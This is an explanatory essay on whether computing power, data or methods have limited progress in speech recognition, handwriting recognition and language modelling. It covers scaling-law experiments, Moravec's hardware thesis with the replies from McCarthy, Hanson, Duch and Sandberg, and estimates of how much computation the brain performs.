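# Data or Computing Power: What Limits AI in Speech, Handwriting and Language

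## What it means for data, computing power or method to be the limit

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words. Handwriting recognition turns images of handwritten letters or digits into searchable digital text. Language modelling, the basis of today's chatbots, predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Machines have become much better at all three over the past half century. During that time computers became faster, collections of examples grew and researchers found better methods, and people still disagree about whether computing power, data or method was the limit on progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, held that performance follows computing power, while others point to data or ideas.

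Modern systems for these tasks learn from examples. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the output fits the examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past progress in AI. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Data means the examples, such as recordings with transcripts, images labelled with the correct letter, or plain text. Algorithmic efficiency depends on method, which here means everything in the software that determines what a model learns from given data and compute, such as the model's design and the training procedure.

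Each task has its own score, and lower is better for all of them. For handwriting, the score is usually the share of images that the system misreads. For speech, it is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words wrongly substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn the radio off now" and the system writes "turn radio of now please", it has left out one word, substituted one and inserted one. That is three errors for five spoken words, or a WER of 60%. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and their usual score is the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text that the model was not trained on. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens.

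### A test for the limit

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) used it to decide which reforms a struggling economy should try first. They assign each obstacle a number equal to the gain in welfare from easing it slightly, ignoring side effects on the other obstacles. The obstacle with the largest number binds most, and one whose number is zero does not bind. They note that a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it lacks demand for investment.

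The same test works for a learning system. Engineers double one input, hold the others fixed and record the gain, then return to the original system and do the same with another input. Suppose a speech recogniser has an error rate of 10%. Doubling its compute lowers the rate to 9.8%, while doubling its recordings instead lowers it to 8%. Data is the binding constraint, because doubling it brings ten times the gain. But this result holds only for that recogniser at that size. After a few more doublings of data, the next one might lower the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, and compute would then be the limit.

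A gain per doubling is also different from a gain per dollar. Suppose doubling the compute costs $1 million and gains 0.2 points, while doubling the transcribed speech costs $50 million and gains 2 points. Data is the limit when gains are measured per doubling, but each million dollars gains 0.2 points if spent on compute and 0.04 if spent on data, so the engineers would sensibly buy compute first.

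It is hard to vary one input while holding the others fixed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the training compute of a language model at roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token. Training a 1-billion-parameter model once through 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. An experimenter who doubles the data must either let compute double or halve the size of the model, and the two choices can give different answers.

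### Strict bottlenecks and sums

People who speak of "the" limit often mean a strict bottleneck, where only the scarcest input matters. This idea has long been known in farming as Liebig's law of the minimum. For example, a plant short of nitrogen will not grow faster with more phosphorus. In the rival, additive view, each shortage separately reduces performance, so more of any input helps a little, and the limit is only the input whose increase would help most.

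*Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) gives both versions as formulas for growth on two nutrients. Let *a* and *b* be the supplies, in units where a supply of 1 allows half the maximum growth when the other nutrient is unlimited. In the strict version, growth as a share of the maximum is the smaller of *a*/(1+*a*) and *b*/(1+*b*). In the additive version, it is 1/(1 + 1/*a* + 1/*b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, so that the first nutrient is scarce, the formulas give the following results.

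| | Strict bottleneck | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scarce nutrient doubled | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Plentiful nutrient doubled | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Both columns pick out the same nutrient as the limit. They disagree about whether the other one is worth buying.

Tang and Riley fitted the formulas to two sets of measurements on algae and six on plants. Both formulas fitted the algae data about equally well, but the strict version fitted the plant data poorly. Most of the algae measurements were taken when at least one nutrient was very scarce, and the two formulas give nearly the same answer in that case. To tell the formulas apart, an experiment has to make both inputs moderately scarce at once.

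An average that rises with each added input is weak evidence that every input helps everywhere. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* pools 765 measurements of plankton growth from experiments that added nutrients to seawater. Mean growth was 0.03 per day with nothing added, and 0.20, 0.42 and 0.73 with one, two and three nutrients. Part of the rise probably reflects warmer water, where researchers tried more of the combinations. The average could also rise this way if only one nutrient limited growth at each site. If plankton in one place lacks iron and in another nitrogen, adding either nutrient raises the average but helps in only one of the two places. Averages over many AI systems can hide bottlenecks in the same way.

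### Scaling laws

For learning systems the counterpart of these growth formulas is the scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs that gives error or loss as a function of model size, data or compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on such trends and found that 45 of them fitted a power law. With a floor, the simplest form is

$$L(x) = E + \frac{A}{x^{\alpha}}$$

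where *x* is the amount of one input, *E* is the floor, *A* sets the size of the gap above the floor, and α sets how fast the gap closes. In words, every doubling of the input removes the same fraction of whatever gap is left. If α were 0.3, a doubling would remove 19% of the gap, and halving it would take about ten times the input. Progress along such a curve never quite stops, but it gets expensive.

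Part of the floor is permanent, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest comes from the inputs the experimenter held fixed, and drops when those grow. Power laws also appear outside text. Li and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Amodei and colleagues in which the word error rate of a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, fell as a power of the amount of training data. But Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far anyone can extend such a curve beyond the measured range, and only 13 of the 51 papers describe training models with more than 2 billion parameters.

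With two inputs the choice between a bottleneck and a sum comes back. A widely used law for language models, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is additive: a floor, plus a term that shrinks as the model grows, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. It follows that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, checked this by training models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text in that range, with repeated passes over it. The benefit of more text grew with the size of the model. That makes sense, since a small model cannot absorb the extra material. They proposed a law with an adjustable bottleneck instead:

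$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *U* the number of distinct tokens, and ρ the sharpness of the bottleneck. When ρ equals α, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula is a plain sum. As ρ grows, the smaller shortage has less effect on the result. For example, shortages of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but raising each to the tenth power, adding them and taking the tenth root gives 4.02. When the team fitted the laws to the smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006 with this law and 0.031 with the additive one. The models are small by current standards, but for training on repeated text the evidence favours something between a plain sum and a strict bottleneck.

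### Several things called compute, and several called data

Arguments about compute often mix up three quantities, each of which can run short separately. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to fit a model to its examples. Run-time compute is what the finished system needs per second or per task. A speech recogniser that takes ten seconds to process one second of speech is useless for live dictation, however little compute its training took. Experimental compute is used to try out ideas, most of which fail. If researchers cannot tell in advance which ideas will work, what looks like a shortage of good methods may be a shortage of compute for testing them.

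Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models. Outsiders seldom see such a breakdown, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company has begun to share.

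A limit on the compute available to run a model can increase the demand for training data. Developers who expect heavy use want a model that needs little compute to run, so, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains, they train a smaller model on more tokens than they would if only training compute mattered. Training compute itself depends on both chips and time. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best way to train on a limited amount of text can require so many sequential steps that it becomes impractical under a deadline, which makes time the limit rather than total compute.

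A shortage of data can mean that too little exists, that developers can't get it, or that too little of it is labelled. People speak for billions of hours a day, but few of those hours are recorded, most of the recordings are private, and only a small fraction have an accurate transcript. Archives hold vast amounts of handwriting that nobody has typed out. Language modelling doesn't need separate labels because the next token in the text serves as the label, which is one reason a conclusion about speech may not apply to text. Distinct tokens also differ from processed tokens, since a model trained on the same book four times processes four times as many tokens as the book contains.

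The limit also depends on the time horizon. A shortage of transcripts may stop a project this year but be solved the next by paying a few million dollars for typing, whereas no single project can speed up the world's chips. Over longer periods, the growth rate of each supply matters most. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the text on the web grows 3% a year and the compute used to train language models grows fourfold. Over five years, that makes 16% more text and about a thousand times the compute. If those rates hold, a developer who is short of compute today may soon be short of text.

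### Why method is not simply a third quantity

Methods have no obvious unit, so Ho and colleagues measure them in units of the other inputs. If a new training procedure needs only 1 billion tokens to reach a performance that used to take 2 billion, effective data has doubled, even though no one has collected more text. They define effective model size and effective compute in the same way, and assume that better methods multiply each by a steady factor every year. They could not separate better use of data from better data, since a better procedure and cleaner text both reduce the amount of data needed.

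That sort of multiplier is convenient, but it hides that a method often changes the rate at which compute can substitute for data. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they could use. With the standard recipe, extra compute went into more passes over the text or a larger model. Past a certain point, both made results worse because the models overfitted, learning patterns peculiar to the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then applied up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, and loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered loss further. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, the team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two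 changes combined.

The test gives different results under the old and new recipes. Under the old recipe, doubling the compute of a large model gained nothing, so data seemed to be an absolute limit. Under the new recipe, doubling the compute helps, even with the same 200 million tokens. The method changed, but the supplies of data and compute did not. So a statement that data or compute is the limit always assumes current methods.

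The amount of extra computing power needed to make up for a shortage of text varies. Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. This takes two forward passes per batch of text instead of the usual one, and they estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers other ways to use computing power in place of fresh text, including having a model paraphrase existing text. Paraphrasing was the better choice for models up to about 600 million parameters and ineffective from 7 billion upwards.

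The amount of compute a better method saves also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer was therefore a useful improvement for someone with a small computer and a revolution for someone with a large one.

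### Inputs that grow together

Computing power and data grew for decades while methods improved, and performance rose along with all three, so it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their own estimates, because new methods and larger scale tended to arrive at the same time.

The inputs also influence one another. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with better methods may gather more data because it also has better data engineers, or less because it is already ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues and assuming that methods improved the use of data by 45% a year. The standard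 analysis gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the unseen quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much companies are assumed to differ. But the error can go in either direction, and nobody knows whether the real correlation is positive or negative.

One partial remedy is to compare models that were built the same way but differ in scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with three generations of Meta's Llama language models to find how much compute alone adds to a combined score on many tests. It attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of about six each year. Across the three generations, however, the estimates range from no fall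 to a factor of 50, mostly because each generation gives a different figure for what compute alone adds.

Whitfill suggests two other ways to deal with the correlation between compute and methods. Analysts could look for an outside event that changed how much compute companies used but not how good their methods were. Or researchers could run experiments in which they set one input themselves and leave the others alone. An experiment removes the correlation, but it is affordable mainly at small scale. The largest model in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated from there to get their figures for commercial systems.

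## The argument that AI performance follows computing power

In the 1970s, while working on computer vision under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, Moravec first argued that AI was limited by computing power. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the computers then used for AI were about a million times less powerful than the nervous system of an intelligent animal. He compared this to early aviation, where a weak engine required a nearly perfect wing, but a strong one could fly even a poor wing, which the builders could then improve. On this view, AI researchers were spending years on a search for efficient methods that might not exist, when crude methods on faster machines would have worked and shown them what to improve.

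McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted that AI performance follows computing power. He wrote that existing ideas might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer needed about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture fully. McCarthy argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that solved the vision problem for a single picture in two days. This is a fair test of a finished method, since a slow machine reaches the same answer as a fast one, only later, but it is less fair to someone still looking for the method. Moravec expected researchers to find good methods by comparing many of them, which they could not do at two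 days per picture.

### What programs could do at 1, 10 and 100 MIPS

The best-known version of the argument came two decades later, when Moravec (1998) claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie has since drawn on both essays for what he called "the compute theory of everything", according to the newsletter MBI Deep Dives.

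Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is an elementary step such as adding two numbers. His first premise is that computers gained abilities in several fields as they reached the same speeds.

| Power | Vision | Print and speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or spot | |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans | Reading most printed and typewritten text |
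| 100 MIPS | Following roads | Learning unusual typefaces from examples; transcribing continuous speech |

He expected coarse three-dimensional vision at 1,000 MIPS and the ability to find objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS. Programs could already find objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS, which is equivalent to under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. This is the kind of slow demonstration that McCarthy had asked for. It shows that the method for this one task existed but computers were too slow.

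Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that programmers had refined by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, using more parameters than anyone could set by hand, so learning from examples worked better. The print readers of the late 1980s, which ran at about 10 MIPS, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Trainable readers appeared once machines passed 100 MIPS, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. Moravec wrote that handwriting readers, such as those that sorted mail for the Post Office and the one in Apple's Newton handheld computer, had developed similarly, but he gave no speeds or dates.

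Moravec's account includes data, since a program that learns needs examples, but he thought computing power determined when learning became practical. This is hard to test because each field supplies only two or three points of comparison, and the later systems had more data and better methods as well as faster machines.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's second premise concerns a period when the computing power available to AI did not grow. He estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) explained that budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. The number of research groups also grew, so each one bought a cheaper machine of about the same speed.

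| Period | Typical machine | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 there was no reason to buy cheaper machines, and the power of each machine began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Moravec partly blamed researchers for the long wait. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he complained that they avoided the subject because they might lose their funding if they admitted that their computers were too weak.

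This is better evidence than the list of abilities, because methods had thirty years to improve while computing power did not grow. If methods alone had been the limit, those years should have produced more progress than they did. In chess, by comparison, computer companies lent programmers their fastest machines throughout the period. From 1956 to 1997, the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold, and the programs' ratings rose from about 800 to over 2700.

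Chess programmers had a method that turned faster computers directly into stronger play: looking further ahead. Moravec claimed in 1976 that brute-force solutions of this kind were known for most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". Chess shows what computing power can do once such a method exists, but it is little evidence about fields that lack one.

The stall held back memory as well as speed. Moravec observed that computers have usually come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. Speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, fills a megabyte in about half a minute. A researcher with a 1-MIPS machine therefore had little memory for data, although tapes and disks held more. Those thirty years would have looked much the same if data had been the limit.

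### Sphinx II and the Newton

Moravec's main example from speech is Sphinx II, a speech recogniser built at Carnegie Mellon University. By his account, it ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialised signal-processing circuits, and could transcribe arbitrary English speakers with a vocabulary of several thousand words. But Moravec also wrote that the system had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, so someone could also cite it as evidence that data, rather than computing power, sets the pace.

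The developers reported smaller figures. In *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System*, Huang, Alleva and colleagues said they trained it on about 7,200 utterances by 84 speakers, which would total only 20 hours even if each lasted ten seconds. Moravec may have meant another version. Still, the team called the availability of large amounts of training data one of the most important contributions to the system. It also learned from 45 million words of newspaper text.

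The SPHINX-II results for 1992 mostly favour a third explanation, better methods. In February, Alleva, Hon and colleagues reported in *Applying SPHINX-II to the DARPA Wall Street Journal CSR Task* that the system had a word error rate of about 20% with a 5,000-word vocabulary. By November the rate was about 5%, with almost the same training recordings. The two tests used different speakers, so the comparison is not exact. If the power of researchers' machines was doubling every year, as Moravec estimated, it less than doubled between the two tests. Huang and colleagues credited the gain to changes in method. For example, describing better how the sound changes over time cut errors by more than 25%, and letting similar parts of different speech sounds share their statistics cut them by 35%.

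Computing power also limited experiments. Alleva and colleagues wrote that their primary problem was running them at all within the available processing and memory. Their original program took 167 seconds to process one second of speech. Rewriting it cut this to 40 seconds, a fourfold gain that would have taken two years at Moravec's rate of hardware improvement. Some of the better methods also needed much more computation. One new way of scoring sounds needed up to ten times as much arithmetic as the old one if programmed in the obvious way. These methods would therefore have been impractical on a 1-MIPS machine, but a faster machine alone would not have corrected the old errors.

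The Newton fits the argument less well. Apple released it in 1993, and its handwriting recognition was bad enough to be mocked in a newspaper cartoon. At the end of 1995 Apple shipped a new recogniser for hand-printed text, which some people called the first usable one. It ran on the same 20 MHz processor as the 1993 model, though not always with the same amount of memory. That processor could start at most one instruction per clock cycle, so it had no more than 20 MIPS, far below the 100 MIPS that Moravec gave for trainable print readers.

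Yaeger's *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs* describes how the new recogniser worked. A neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, estimated which letter each group of pen strokes represented. The recogniser then searched for the most likely words. The network scored its first choice too highly, so a single misread letter could rule out the correct word. Changing the training to give more weight to second and third choices made the network about one percentage point less accurate on single letters but cut word errors by about 30%. The slow processor did affect the design, since Yaeger's team had to store most of the network's parameters in one byte each. But a shortage of run-time compute cannot explain why the 1993 recogniser was so much worse. Training compute might explain part of the difference, because the handheld's speed did not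 limit the computers used for training.

### Hanson's and Duch's objections

The journal published comments on Moravec's paper together with his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI advanced. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the most powerful machine any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

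Moravec replied that supercomputers had been too expensive for AI and that the Connection Machine had not helped much. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation already ran at 20. He wrote that others had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got little use. This largely answers Hanson's question for robotics, though it relies on one person's recollection. Moravec also mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once for weeks over the holidays. Training could therefore use far more arithmetic than the speed of one machine suggests, and his charts omit this.

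Moravec also considered pooling computers. Giving the computers of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would multiply each remaining site's power by 100, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but he thought the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that even then a tenth of the money would go to a hundredth of the researchers, so each would still have ten times as much. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but he maintained that computing power was the pacing factor under the circumstances of the time. A speed of 100 trillion operations per second is 100 million MIPS, which was his estimate of the human brain's capacity based on a comparison with the retina. He was therefore accepting that hardware of human capacity would not produce human-level AI straight away.

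Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power limited those fields. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had collected his evidence from the fields most likely to support him. Moravec replied that AI's founders had been wrong to imitate only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether hardware speed would also determine how quickly that knowledge could be acquired. Moravec did not answer directly. He expected bigger systems to require much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would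 pay for it.

That objection is valid, and it limits the thesis to some fields. Moravec came close to accepting this in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). He allowed that the belief that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Speech and handwriting recognition are sensing tasks, so his case is stronger for them than for AI as a whole.

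Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, raised an apparent counterexample. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it had achieved little. Duch considered speed necessary but thought that an intelligent machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied without mentioning the Japanese project. He repeated that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed, and pointed out that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but now drove across the country.

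The project reached its planned speed. In their evaluation, Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues put the result at 150 million inferences per second, roughly 1,500 times the speed of a typical workstation when the project began. Its applications never got beyond demonstrations. This rules out the claim that speed alone is enough, but Moravec's claim was weaker. The project also had an aim besides speed. *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran it, describes a plan to combine parallel processing with logic programming, in which programmers state facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project therefore applied its extra speed to one particular method. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the project had veered away from advancing AI.

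Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, asked how much algorithms matter. Moravec mentioned in his reply that more specialised designs seemed much better than neural networks for controlling robots, which would mean that algorithms mattered a good deal. Neural networks have since become the standard method in speech, handwriting and language.

### Trading researchers for machines

A few days after his concession to Hanson, Moravec turned his intuition into a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with support. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have powerful enough machines in about year 20.

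Now suppose the funder keeps only *N* of the 1,000 researchers and divides all the computing power among them. Each has 1000/*N* times as much, and the hardware is ready in year

$$T = 20 - \log_2\!\left(\frac{1000}{N}\right)$$

because every doubling saves a year. Moravec worked through four cases. The last column below multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

| Researchers | Power per researcher | Hardware ready | Researcher-years available |
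|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 140 |

For ten researchers, the formula gives 13.4, which Moravec rounded up. He assumed the remaining researchers would get only their former colleagues' share of the computing budget. If the saved salaries were also spent on computers, each of the last three dates would be another six to twelve months earlier.

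Dismissing 99% of the researchers saves only six years, because the money buys a one-off increase in computing power, while the falling cost of computing doubles the power available every year. The ten who remain must also make all the necessary discoveries in less than 1% of the working time. Moravec did not believe they could, because many contributions depend on luck, which requires many attempts. An AI that needed a $10-million-a-year computer would also have few uses until computing became cheaper.

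So *T* is only the earliest date AI could arrive. In this model, AI needs both the hardware and the researchers' discoveries, so it arrives when the later of the two is ready. Moravec calculated the hardware date but had no way to calculate when the discoveries would be finished. If they took until year 25, faster machines would not bring AI sooner unless they also sped up the discoveries.

Hanson called this the start of a model. What it lacked was the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. Better still would be a production function, the economist's term for a formula that gives output from inputs. Here the output would be the rate of successful trials, and the inputs would be the MIPS of the machines and the number of researchers. One simple form, which Hanson did not specify, would be

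$$R = c\,M^{a}N^{b}$$

where *R* is the rate of successful trials, *M* the power of each researcher's machine, *N* the number of researchers and *c* a constant. The exponents *a* and *b* say how strongly the rate responds to each input. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the power of the others' machines multiplies *R* by 2<sup>*a*−*b*</sup>. This speeds up research if *a* is larger than *b* and slows it down if *b* is larger. If *a* were 0.6 and *b* 0.4, for instance, research would go about 15% faster, and with the numbers reversed it would go about 13% slower. Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace suggests a large *a*, but his lottery tickets suggest that *b* is not small either. Neither he nor Hanson had measurements of the two.

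Hanson added that if each researcher stayed as productive no matter how many were hired, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Each trial would cost less then, and with enough people the work would take almost no time. Earlier research makes sense only if people hired all at once later could not do it as well, for example because some discoveries have to build on others.

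## How much computing power a nervous system is worth

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain can be used to test the claim that hardware sets the pace of AI. People recognise speech with part of their brain. If the computing power of that part is known, one can check whether speech recognition became good at about the time computers became that fast.

### From the retina to the whole brain

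Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry its results to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports edges and movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina is therefore worth

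$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 10 \text{ per second} \times 100 \text{ instructions} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec offered two checks on this total. First, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which would hold 100 million megabytes at one byte each. At the usual ratio in computers of one megabyte per MIPS, that matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. Second, the chess machine Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Neither check is strong.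 By Moravec's own account, computers keep their ratio of memory to speed because customers like it, and he had no separate evidence for the fraction of Kasparov's brainpower that went into chess.

Moravec used the same conversion for insects. Dividing the human brain's estimated 100 million MIPS among its 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, so a housefly with 100,000 neurons is equivalent to 100 MIPS. The computer that steered Navlab, a road-following vehicle, had the same power. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) described industrial robots with 10 MIPS as barely insect-like. They could track a few hand-picked landmarks, but they lost their way when a corridor was blocked or a bar code had shifted, much as a moth that steers by the moon gets trapped by a streetlight. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody had tested a robot and an insect on the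 same task, and a fly does much more than follow a route.

The insect figures also show a problem with the conversion. At 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, the retina's roughly 100 million neurons would be equivalent to 100,000 MIPS, a hundred times the figure Moravec started from. He scaled from the retina to the human brain by volume but from the human brain to the fly by neuron count, and the two methods give very different amounts of computing power per neuron.

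*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, run on chips designed to imitate neurons. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. Such a processor can perform about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a million times Moravec's figure for the housefly. A simulation may not need all of them, and a program that only behaved like a fly might need far fewer. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a faithful copy of a small brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call the models "severely data-constrained", because researchers rarely have both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same animal.

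### Volume, neurons or synapses

In the peer commentary to which Hanson also contributed, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical enough to serve as a yardstick. It is highly optimised for one job, has a very regular structure and has to be flat, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might do more computing in the same space. He also thought that Moravec should have counted neurons, because differences in tissue made volumes impossible to compare. The brain has 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> neurons, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina.

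Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small, but Sandberg's own factor of 1,000 to 10,000 implies that it is 10 to 100 times too large. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by that factor gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS.

Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. He agreed that the retina is not typical, but defended using volume because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy. He therefore expected it to maximise useful computation per unit of volume. He suggested that a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He was unsure whether relying on the retina made his total too high or too low. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make the total too high.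 But the total could be too low if evolution found better designs for the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent.

Two decades later, Joseph Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy collected the possible scaling factors in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and applied each to Moravec's figure for the retina.

| Scaled by | Brain relative to retina | Brain, in operations per second |
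|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup> |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Volume or mass | 4,000–100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> |
| Synapses | 100,000–1,000,000 | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |

Moravec's total is at the top of the range of estimates based on volume, partly because sources disagree by a factor of 20 about the weight of a retina. Only an estimate based on synapses is higher. Synapses are probably the best measure for Sandberg's point that the cortex is densely wired, and using them would have supported his conclusion that Moravec's estimate was too small.

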